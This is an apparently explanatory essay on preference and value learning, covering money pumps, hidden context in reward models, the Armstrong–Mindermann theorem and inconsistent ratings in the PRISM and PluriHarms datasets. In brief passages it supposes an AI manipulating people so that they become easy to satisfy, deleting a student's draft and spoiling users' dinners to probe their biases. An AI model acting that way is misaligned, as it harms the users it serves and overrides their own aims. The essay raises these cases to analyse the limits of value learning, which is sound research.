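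Broome suggested two ways to keep transitivity from becoming an empty requirement. We could count outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes if they have no good reason to prefer either. Both solutions imply that some preferences are irrational even if they are consistent with all the person's other preferences. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume reject this, because they hold that reason can criticise how preferences fit together but not the preferences themselves. Broome concluded that these philosophers can't use transitivity to criticise anyone's choices.

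James Dreier tried to avoid this conclusion by asking what Maurice cares about. If Maurice would rather stay at home having turned down Rome than go mountaineering, his circular preferences reflect a real concern. If he had never noticed the circle, he is irrational. Mamou objects that this test picks out the wrong people. One example is Mauricette, who loves skiing more than staying at home and loves Rome more than skiing, but feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences form the same circle and seem just as reasonable, yet she fails the test because her concern is about Rome. In Mamou's view, standard decision theory starts from a description of the options and provides no way to judge whether that description is legitimate.

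A learner can test its predictions and reject a redescription that fits old choices but fails on new ones. But framing effects are fairly regular, so a learner that treated "200 saved" and "400 die" as different outcomes might predict people's answers to new problems rather well. Politeness and framing could therefore both pass the test, though most people would want an AI to respect only politeness.

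### Exploiting an inconsistent chooser

A common argument for consistency is the money pump, which Lichtenstein and Slovic described to their gamblers. Maurice could start with a ticket for a mountaineering trip, pay £1 to swap it for a trip to Rome, £1 to swap that for a week at home, and another £1 to get the mountaineering ticket back. He would then have his original ticket and £3 less. Preferences that depend on the choice set can be exploited in the same way. A café owner could display the large size and charge a customer 10p to swap a small coffee for a medium, then cover up the large and charge 10p to swap back.

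Maurice could protect himself by looking ahead. If he knows that someone will offer him mountaineering as soon as he settles on a week at home, he can stop at Rome, having paid £1 for a trip he prefers to mountaineering. Philosophers have designed more elaborate sequences of offers to exploit people who look ahead, but most people rarely meet anyone who arranges such offers.

Redescription also weakens the argument. If Maurice really minds looking like a coward, the final offer harms him by turning a pleasant week at home into an embarrassing one, and he pays to escape the embarrassment. His loss then shows that somebody has found a way to put pressure on him, which can happen even to people with consistent preferences.

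A more radical reply is that losing the £3 needn't bother Maurice as much as it bothers an observer. By his own standards he made three improvements, and the observer is using one of his preferences, for more money, to criticise the others. If preferences are taken literally, even a small inconsistency could affect many other choices. Someone who considers an apple worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2 could move from any amount of money to any other through trades that seem fair at each step. They could say that becoming less consistent would be as good as becoming more consistent. In practice, people with inconsistent preferences don't treat all amounts of money as equal, and most would want their £3 back.

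An AI acting for Maurice could therefore safely refuse the whole circuit of trades, whose only effect is to cost him £3. It would still have to decide where to send him. He could break the circle by giving up any one of his three preferences, and the threat of exploitation gives him no reason to give up one rather than another.

### A score fitted without the context

Developers train a reward model by fitting one score per answer to the comparisons they have, and the fit produces scores even if no consistent ranking could have generated those comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what these scores mean when people's judgments depend on "hidden context", the paper's term for information that affects the judgments but doesn't reach the reward model. This can include the rater's identity, the date, the criterion the rater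 had in mind or a passing mood.

Suppose an assistant can answer a user's questions in three ways. Answer A is a single line, B is a full explanation, and C is the same explanation padded with anecdotes. In 60 per cent of the comparisons, the user is at work and prefers A to B and B to C. In the other 40 per cent, the user is at leisure and prefers B to C and C to A. The reward model receives the comparisons but not the setting.

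| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A wins most of its comparisons with each rival, but B has the most wins in total, so the reward model ranks B first. If the data contain every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict the right total number of wins for each answer. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by total wins. B's score comes out about 0.3 above A's, and the model therefore predicts that the user will prefer B to A about 58 per cent of the time, although the true figure is 40 per cent.

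This way of ranking is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning ranks options by Borda count when comparisons are plentiful and every pair is equally likely to appear. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to choose a candidate that beats every other head to head, as A does here.

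If the developer removes C, A leads B by 0.6 expected wins to 0.4. The ranking of A and B has changed although the user's judgments about them haven't. The fitted scores therefore depend on an irrelevant alternative, as the café customer's order did. The choices of a user who followed the Bradley-Terry model would never depend on one.

Changing how often each pair appears can have the same effect. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when no set of scores fits the data exactly, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. In the example, A and B tie if their pair appears twice as often as each of the other pairs, and A leads if it appears more often than that. A developer could therefore change which answer wins without learning anything new about the user.

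If the two settings are two groups of people, the larger group also has a reason to lie. If the 60 per cent who want A claimed to prefer C to B, B's expected wins would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and C's would rise from 0.4 to 1.0, so A would come first with 1.2.

### The same judgments with different stakes

The Borda count isn't necessarily the wrong answer. B might well be the best choice for a user who finds it nearly as good as A at work and much better at leisure. One natural standard is the average utility of each answer across settings. The table gives invented utilities for two users whose comparisons would look exactly the same:

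| Answer | First user at work | First user at leisure | First user's average | Second user at work | Second user at leisure | Second user's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 10 | 8 | 9.2 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 9.4 | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 0 | 9 | 3.6 |

B is best on average for the first user and A for the second, but the reward model would rank B first for both. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method that uses only the comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data, because a comparison records which answer someone preferred but not by how much.

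Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but a minority need this information badly. The Borda count depends only on how an answer ranks in each context, so it gives too little weight to the minority's much greater need. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences would gain influence.

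They also identify a case in which hidden context does little harm. If it acts like random noise that affects every option in the same way, preference learning usually still ranks the options by average utility. Slips and passing distractions may act this way, but framing effects and politeness favour particular options.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. Judging each answer by the bottom of its estimated range cut this to 13 per cent in the better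 of two versions, and made the model only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. The ranges were also wider for the combined data than for either half alone, so a developer can treat a wide range as a sign that some context is missing, though it doesn't show which context.

Comparisons between pairs of answers may not reveal what kinds of people made them. If half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. Yet the first population could compromise on B and the second on C, since these are everyone's second choices in their respective populations. Raheja and Pochhi report that such groups can be identified only if raters rank at least three answers at a time.

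### Differences that are hard to see

A similar reversal can occur even if everybody would agree, after careful thought, about which answer is best. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies raters with limited time and attention. In this model,

log odds of choosing A over B = default tendency + attention × true difference in value

where the log odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. A default tendency might be a habit of picking the first answer. A 50–50 split can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way raters rarely notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent paragraph. The Bradley-Terry model interprets both cases as a small difference in value.

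Xing gives an exact test of whether one set of scores can fit the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds for each pair equal the difference between two scores, so they must sum to zero around any cycle of options because each score is added once and subtracted once. In one of Xing's examples, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Raters can easily tell B from C but struggle to tell A from either, perhaps because B and C are two drafts of the same essay and A has a different layout. At one signal strength, they prefer A to B and A to C 60 per cent of the time each, and B to C 88 per cent of the time. The log odds from A to B, B to C and back to A are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4, which sum to 2.0, so no set of scores fits.

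Every majority in this example is correct, yet a fitted reward model ranks B above A. B's expected wins are about 1.28 and A's are about 1.20, because B beats C so often.

Passing the test wouldn't prove that the scores are right. If raters favour a familiar format to the same degree in every comparison, the format adds to an answer's score, and the log odds still sum to zero. Xing also proves that comparisons alone can't separate value, attention and default tendencies, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help. Even when a developer knows how attentive the raters are, halving their attention roughly quadruples the minimum number of judgments needed to tell which of two similar answers is better.

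Xing looked for these circles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from different language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds was circular. Chance alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average, and more than 3.5 per cent only one time in 20. A single score per model is therefore a close approximation, though not quite correct. The votes pool many visitors and topics, so hidden context could have produced the circles without any lapse of attention.

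Some training methods don't use scores. Raheja and Pochhi describe one, Nash learning, which searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example with the user's two settings, it would select A. Nash learning handles circular preferences, but as Xing points out, a method can predict what raters choose without showing which answer they would prefer after careful thought.

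### Giving the model the context

If hidden context causes these problems, an obvious solution is to give that context to the reward model. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) does this by adding a description of the context to the question and answer. For example, the better answer to why the sky is blue depends on whether the person asking wants a scientific account or an explanation for a five-year-old. The paper borrows Sen's distinction between basic value judgments, which apply in all circumstances, and non-basic ones, which don't. Many of the judgments developers collect from raters are non-basic.

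Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which each preference reverses under a different context. An ordinary reward model chose the right answer 51 per cent of the time without the context, no better than guessing, and 87 per cent with it. A model they trained to use context reached 98.5 per cent. They had generated the examples with a language model and made the right answer clear, so real situations will be harder. In their study, 16 to 32 of a user's past choices were also enough to infer a useful profile of that user. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) likewise describes a model that infers the relevant criterion from a few example comparisons.

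Another approach keeps the person's preferences fixed and lets the context change how much each feature of a situation matters. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a robot working near a stove. When the stove heats up, distance from it becomes important, but the user's preference for safety over speed stays the same. The robot therefore doesn't have to learn a new reward function from scratch. In a study, 12 participants were able to teach a robot their own preferences in this way.

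The assumption is sensible for a hot stove, where the context changes the danger, but less sensible for the disease problem. A learner could explain the students' answers by giving deaths more weight when the question mentions them, but it would then treat the wording as a good reason to choose a different programme. Recording the context makes a framing effect easier to predict, but the learner still has to decide whether to act on the effect.

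Context-aware models also don't specify how to weigh one context against another. With separate scores for work and leisure, the assistant can give the user a one-line answer in the office and a full explanation at home. Separate scores are enough as long as the assistant knows the setting and its answer affects only that setting. But if the user asks for one default style, or wants advice about a job that would take up more evenings, the assistant has to weigh the two sets of preferences against each other.

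The scores don't determine the weights. As Pukdee and colleagues note, comparisons determine only the gaps between scores within a context, so they can't show whether the user is better off with a good answer at work or a good answer at home. The sizes of the gaps can't be compared across contexts either, unless a given gap means the same thing in every context. Someone might choose one font over another 99 per cent of the time and one medical treatment over another only 60 per cent of the time, and still care far more about the treatment.

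Pitis and colleagues mention several ways of combining contexts, including the Borda count, average utility and a jury of selected viewpoints, but don't choose between them. The same question arises when the contexts are different groups of people. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for deciding who should receive humanitarian aid first, though the model has so far learned only from synthetic data. It combines eight sets of weights according to each participant's background, so that it doesn't average different cultures' judgments into a rule that none of them holds. Such a model could predict how people in each culture would distribute the aid, but an agency with a single budget would still have to decide how to combine those judgments.

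## Why behaviour alone does not determine a person's utility function

People whose choices fit no single ranking may still have a ranking that they sometimes fail to act on. A value learner that takes this view has to infer both what a person wants and how they go wrong in pursuing it from the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner can't separate the two from behaviour alone. More data wouldn't help, because the result holds even if the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

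### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. The reward function R scores every action in every situation. The planner p is whatever turns those scores into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy π, the full rule for what the person does:

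p(R) = π

The learner is given the person's policy π and must infer their reward function R. Any pair of a planner and a reward function that produces π is compatible with the person's behaviour. The theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Any reward function can be paired with this planner, so even a complete record of behaviour rules none of them out.

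Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is that the zero point and unit of the reward scale are arbitrary, which is harmless. The second is that different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in one environment but not in another, so observing the person in more environments can distinguish them. Observing more environments doesn't help here, because the planner that ignores its input fits the person's behaviour in all of them.

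In terms of probability, the learner needs to know how likely the behaviour is under each reward function:

P(π | R) = sum over planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

A value learner can't infer a person's utility function from behaviour without P(p), the probability it assigns to each planner before seeing any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

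### Five accounts of one robot

The blue-minimising robot fires if enough blue is in view and otherwise moves on. At least five pairs of a planner and a reward function are compatible with this policy, and they have very different implications for an AI meant to help the robot.

| Planner | Reward function | What a helpful AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: runs the program whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything | Anything, since nothing matters to the robot |
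| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the program prescribes, 0 for anything else | Keep the robot running its program |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the program prescribes, 0 for anything else | Stop the robot from running its program |
| Tries to destroy blue objects, but mistakes holograms for objects and trusts its camera | Higher when there is less blue in the world | Switch off the projector and remove the lens |
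| Tries to kill cancer cells, but can recognise them only by their dye | Higher when there are fewer cancer cells | Find the undyed cancer cells and protect healthy cells that took up the dye |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the first three degenerate. The indifferent planner is close to Alexander's view of the robot as a behaviour-executor. Most people would find the last two pairs more natural. Armstrong develops the fifth in *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering*, where some healthy cells are blue, some cancer cells aren't, and some dye floats freely in the body. A robot that detects only blue will make mistakes in all three cases.

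Once we fill in each planner's details, all five accounts predict the same behaviour in every room, with or without the hologram, lens or mirror. Sending the robot into more rooms would therefore never show which account is right.

### How badly an ignorant helper can do

Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one, according to a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to an AI that can't rule out any reward function. Whatever policy π the AI itself follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible:

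max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Suppose an AI has to bring someone tea or coffee, and the reward for each drink lies between −1 and 1. If the AI always brings tea, it risks a regret of 2, the worst possible, because tea might be worth −1 and coffee 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0 whichever drink is worth 1, so its regret is 1, half of the worst case. No other policy has a better guarantee, because making either drink more likely increases the regret if the person prefers the other.

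The bound is a worst case and doesn't show that such a bad result is likely. An AI with sensible expectations about what people want would do much better than a coin toss, but it couldn't have learned those expectations from behaviour alone.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and Occam's razor tells them to prefer the simplest. A formal version measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. One might hope that the strange pairs in the table would turn out to be complicated, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are among the simplest:

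1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. Describing the policy therefore takes hardly any more code than describing the pair.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair with a little extra code, such as "ignore the rewards and do this".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest compatible pair, whatever that is.

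A preference for simplicity can mislead a learner about the robot's purpose. The robot's program refers only to a colour threshold, whereas the fifth account also has to describe cancer. The learner would therefore favour leaving cancer out, even if surgeons had built the robot to cure it.

Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible pair of planner and reward function from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner p, written −p, as the planner that treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed. Applying −p to −R reverses the signs twice, so it gives the same policy as applying p to R. The behaviour of someone who loves their children and looks after them well therefore also fits someone who hates their children and is very bad at harming them. The reversed pair needs very little extra code, and sometimes none, since "choose the lowest score" is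 no longer than "choose the highest". Penalising programs that run slowly doesn't solve the problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that similar tricks would defeat other measures of simplicity.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that these results have limits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that writes the correct pair as a single 0 and makes every other pair extremely long. The results therefore apply only to "reasonable" languages, in which steps like reversing a sign take little code. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

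"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" does not prove that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones. It conjectures this, on the grounds that a sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. The conjecture could be wrong. If brains contain something like goals and a planner, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might contain them too, however complicated they are. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. But the negated pair would still be about as short as the sensible one, so this objection doesn't affect the more worrying half of the result.

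Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because a similar argument could be made against physics. One could describe the universe with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list everything that will ever happen, yet simplicity has served physicists well. But predicting the result of every possible experiment would achieve most of what physics is for, while a value learner that could predict every choice a person makes would still have to decide which choices to help with.

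### Which wording caused the mistake?

Nobody is likely to build an AI that infers that parents hate their children. Context effects cause more trouble in practice because the competing explanations for them are all believable.

Take a student who would choose the certain rescue in the disease problem when the question describes lives saved, and the gamble when it describes deaths. There are at least three explanations:

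- The student prefers the certain rescue. The wording about lives saved reveals this preference, and the wording about deaths leads the student to pick the worse option.
- The student prefers the gamble. The wording about deaths reveals this preference, and the wording about lives saved leads to the mistake.
- The student makes no mistakes and cares about the wording itself.

The first two explanations are a planner-reward pair and its negative. The second reverses both the student's preference and which wording leads to the mistake. Neither is simpler than the other, both predict the same answers even to a thousand more questions of this kind, and a psychologist could reasonably defend either.

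Even when an error seems obvious, we need more than behavioural data to identify it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Almost anyone would call this a bias, but nobody would say the same about paying more for chocolate that tastes better. The price depends on a detail of the situation in both cases, and we distinguish between them using our views about which details should matter.

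The same question arises when someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert. A recommendation system could infer that the person likes the product, or that the advert overrode their judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI could have an incentive to exploit this ambiguity. If it assigns even a small probability to the hypothesis that manipulated behaviour reveals what people truly want, it may expect a higher reward from making them easy to satisfy.

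### Looking inside

One response is to use evidence other than behaviour. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win his money, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the only hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both explain her call.

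If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to find out whether she is trying to win or lose. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 per cent. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50 per cent. We could tell her aim from this code as long as the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. Brains don't have labels, so neuroscientists would have to work out what each signal represents before they could read a person's aims. The blue-minimising robot is harder still, because we know its whole program and no part of it represents a goal.

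### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms avoid the theorem by choosing the planner in advance. Boltzmann rationality, for example, assumes that people usually pick the better option but make random mistakes. This excludes the parent who hates their children and leaves much less ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour then determines the reward function up to a "potential", an adjustment whose parts cancel out over time.

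Suppose a person discounts rewards by 1 per cent for each day of delay. A learner could subtract 990 points from the reward for arriving in a town and add 1,000 points for leaving the next day. On the day of arrival, that bonus is worth 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 points, so the two changes cancel and the person's behaviour stays the same. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), observing the person in a second environment where actions have sufficiently different consequences can remove this ambiguity and identify the rewards up to a constant.

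The assumption works well for slips but badly for framing effects. If the student answers the same number of questions in each wording, a Boltzmann model that ignores the wording will infer that the student is indifferent between the certain rescue and the gamble, even though the student has a firm preference each time.

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the assumed planner a learner can tolerate. A learner that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate any. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about how random people's mistakes are, since this only rescales the inferred rewards. But if it is even slightly wrong about how people discount the future, or about how their actions affect the world, the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one.

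The town example suggests why. If the learner's discount is 2 per cent instead of 1, the later bonus is worth only 980, and the learner infers that the person loses 10 points by visiting the town. The adjustment can be arbitrarily large, so it can outweigh the person's real reasons for going there. These are worst cases, though, and typical errors could be much smaller. Skalse and Abate recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and combining it with other sources of data.

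As a compromise, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes assuming that human raters are less rational where a bias is likely, so that those ratings influence the reward model less. This should limit the damage from bias, but someone has to decide which ratings to distrust. Trusting the student less whenever a question mentions deaths would favour the certain rescue, while reducing trust in both answers equally would leave them tied.

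### Modelling known biases

Psychologists know a good deal about the mistakes people make, so a learner could build this knowledge into its planner. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biases can be useful to a learner that models them correctly. In one of their examples, two rewards of different sizes lie near a hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are, so the learner finds out nothing about them. An over-optimistic person heads for the larger reward, so the learner can infer where it is. But a learner that wrongly assumes the person is rational can end up with worse estimates than it started with.

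Assuming the wrong bias is dangerous too. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights, probably because people underestimate how long tasks take. A learner that attributed the missed deadline to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

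Even assuming the right bias may not be enough to determine a person's utility function. Many studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of about 1/(1 + t). Skalse and Abate (2024) illustrate this with a gym membership in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home seems better. A naive planner, which doesn't foresee this change of mind, buys the membership and never uses it.

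Suppose the learner knows that the person is a naive planner and knows the exact discounting formula. The same behaviour also fits someone with quite different wants, such as these invented ones:

| | Buying | Exercising | Later benefits | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Second person | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The second person likes being a gym member, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. At the start, both people value buying a membership 1 point more than not buying one, and at the gym they value going home 1 point more than exercising. Under Boltzmann rationality, they would even make mistakes equally often. But without discounting, the first person's best plan is to exercise, by 13 points to 0, while the second person's is to buy the membership and go home. An AI should encourage the first person to exercise and leave the second alone,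 but it can't tell from their behaviour which one it is dealing with.

Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly all environments. A learner can have an exact model of how someone's preferences shift over time and still be unable to determine what that person would do if their preferences stayed the same. It would also need a reason to favour the preferences the person had when making the plan over the ones they have at the gym.

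### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could discover people's biases for itself. They simulated twelve kinds of agent, including short-sighted, overconfident and impatient ones, moving around small mazes, and trained a neural network to imitate how each agent planned. Because of the theorem, they still needed assumptions. They assumed that each agent planned the same way in every maze. They also assumed either that the learner knew the true rewards in some mazes or that the agents were close to rational. They built in the assumption of near-rationality by first training the network to imitate a rational agent.

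They judged each method by how much of the available reward an AI would collect if it acted on the inferred reward function:

| Method | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner in mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
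| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The method in the last row inferred almost worthless reward functions but predicted behaviour best. For a perfectly rational agent in new mazes, it predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the same method with a rational starting point. This illustrates the theorem, since a learner can predict people well while being wrong about what they want. Developers therefore can't check an inferred reward function just by testing its predictions.

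Learning a planner was better than assuming the wrong one, but when the agent was perfectly rational, the neural networks collected only about 87 per cent of the reward, compared with 98 per cent for a method that used an exact planner. Real people may also plan differently in different tasks, and Shah and colleagues tested only simulated agents.

### Testing the user

A learner that can act as well as watch has another option. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while an AI sees only the choices.

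Suppose a user chooses between two restaurants that serve a good meal 50 and 30 per cent of the time. The user remembers every good meal correctly but remembers 40 per cent of the bad ones as good. The first restaurant then seems good 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 70 per cent of the time, and the second 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 58 per cent. Biechy and colleagues proved that this user's choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose restaurants are good 70 and 58 per cent of the time. An AI that sees only the choices can only guess which user it is watching.

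Intervening can help if the bias depends on what the user already believes. People with confirmation bias discount bad results more when they are more confident. If the AI arranges a long enough run of bad meals at a restaurant the user trusts, an unbiased user will give up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias will keep going back. The test doesn't work for every bias. If a user sometimes remembers good meals as bad but always remembers bad meals correctly, a run of bad meals looks the same to this user as to an unbiased one.

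The method also assumes that everyone wants good meals, so it can detect a distorted belief but can't discover an unknown aim. In the disease problem, the student knows all the facts, so there is no false belief to detect. Many users would also object to an AI that spoiled their dinners to learn about them.

### Borrowing people's judgments about mistakes

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. These normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann call them, are beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. If researchers could identify a small set of them, a learner might be able to infer the rest from data.

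Sometimes a modest assumption is enough. Assuming that people prefer more money, for example, was enough to identify the mistake in Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles, but no assumption that uncontroversial would settle the disease problem.

A commenter on Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* suggested that an AI could first ask people how they want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learn from the lives they chose. Shah replied that this assumes people may be mistaken in anything they do, except in what they say about how they want to live. He thought this assumption was better than most of its kind but still possibly wrong. For example, people say they don't want an AI to manipulate them, but they might be better off if they let it argue with them about what they care about. The commenter agreed that their own idea of how they wanted their life to go was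 almost certainly mistaken.

People's judgments about mistakes also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour, and another in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side.

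## Evidence from the human ratings used to train AI

Slovic and Tversky could see people change their minds about gambles because they asked each person twice. Developers who train chatbots usually ask each rater about an answer only once, so they can't tell whether the rating reflects a settled view or a passing one. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had rated the same or nearly the same text more than once.

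### One greeting, three scores

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to chat with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each person's opening message. The person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The chat then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at a time.

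Ghafouri and colleagues compared texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In PRISM they found 683 pairs of texts that the same person had rated and that had a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of a rater's score shifts. They found that 136 pairs, or 20 per cent, were inconsistent.

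That figure depends heavily on which pairs count. A wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold gives 55 per cent. And although 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, only 65 also had identical answers, so in the others the scores may differ because the answers did. For a closer look, Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. Scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average, and the researchers sorted them into four groups:

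| Classification | Cases | Example of an answer | One person's scores for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference to report | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misread the answer or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47 and 1 |
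| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

This sorting relied on the researchers' judgment, including their view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but that follows largely from how they defined the group. They acknowledge that a missing preference and a very unstable one can produce the same scores. Since they examined only inconsistent cases, the table also can't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

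PRISM's design suggests another explanation for the greeting's scores. People rated it alongside other answers, and some may have used the slider mainly to show which answer on the screen they liked best. Someone doing this could give the greeting 100 next to a garbled reply and 10 next to three warmer ones, even if their ranking of all five never changed. These scores would mislead a reward model trained on them directly, but not one trained only on which answer won on each screen. Kirk and colleagues collected scores partly because a developer can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse, and they acknowledge that the slider makes each person's ratings noisier.

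### Two ways to ask about a reactor

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes the other dataset, in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Nobody saw a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7. This produced only seven pairs of prompts, but nearly 100 people had rated each pair, which gave 673 observations. In 240 of these (36 per cent), the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

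A careful rater should produce many of these differences. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two versions of the same request in the final set. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt worse than the other in four of the seven pairs. In one of these pairs, both prompts ask for a story about children tormenting a cat, but only one asks for injuries and a slow decline. The paper's detailed breakdown implies that the rater gave the worse prompt a clearly higher score in about 106 of the 240 cases.

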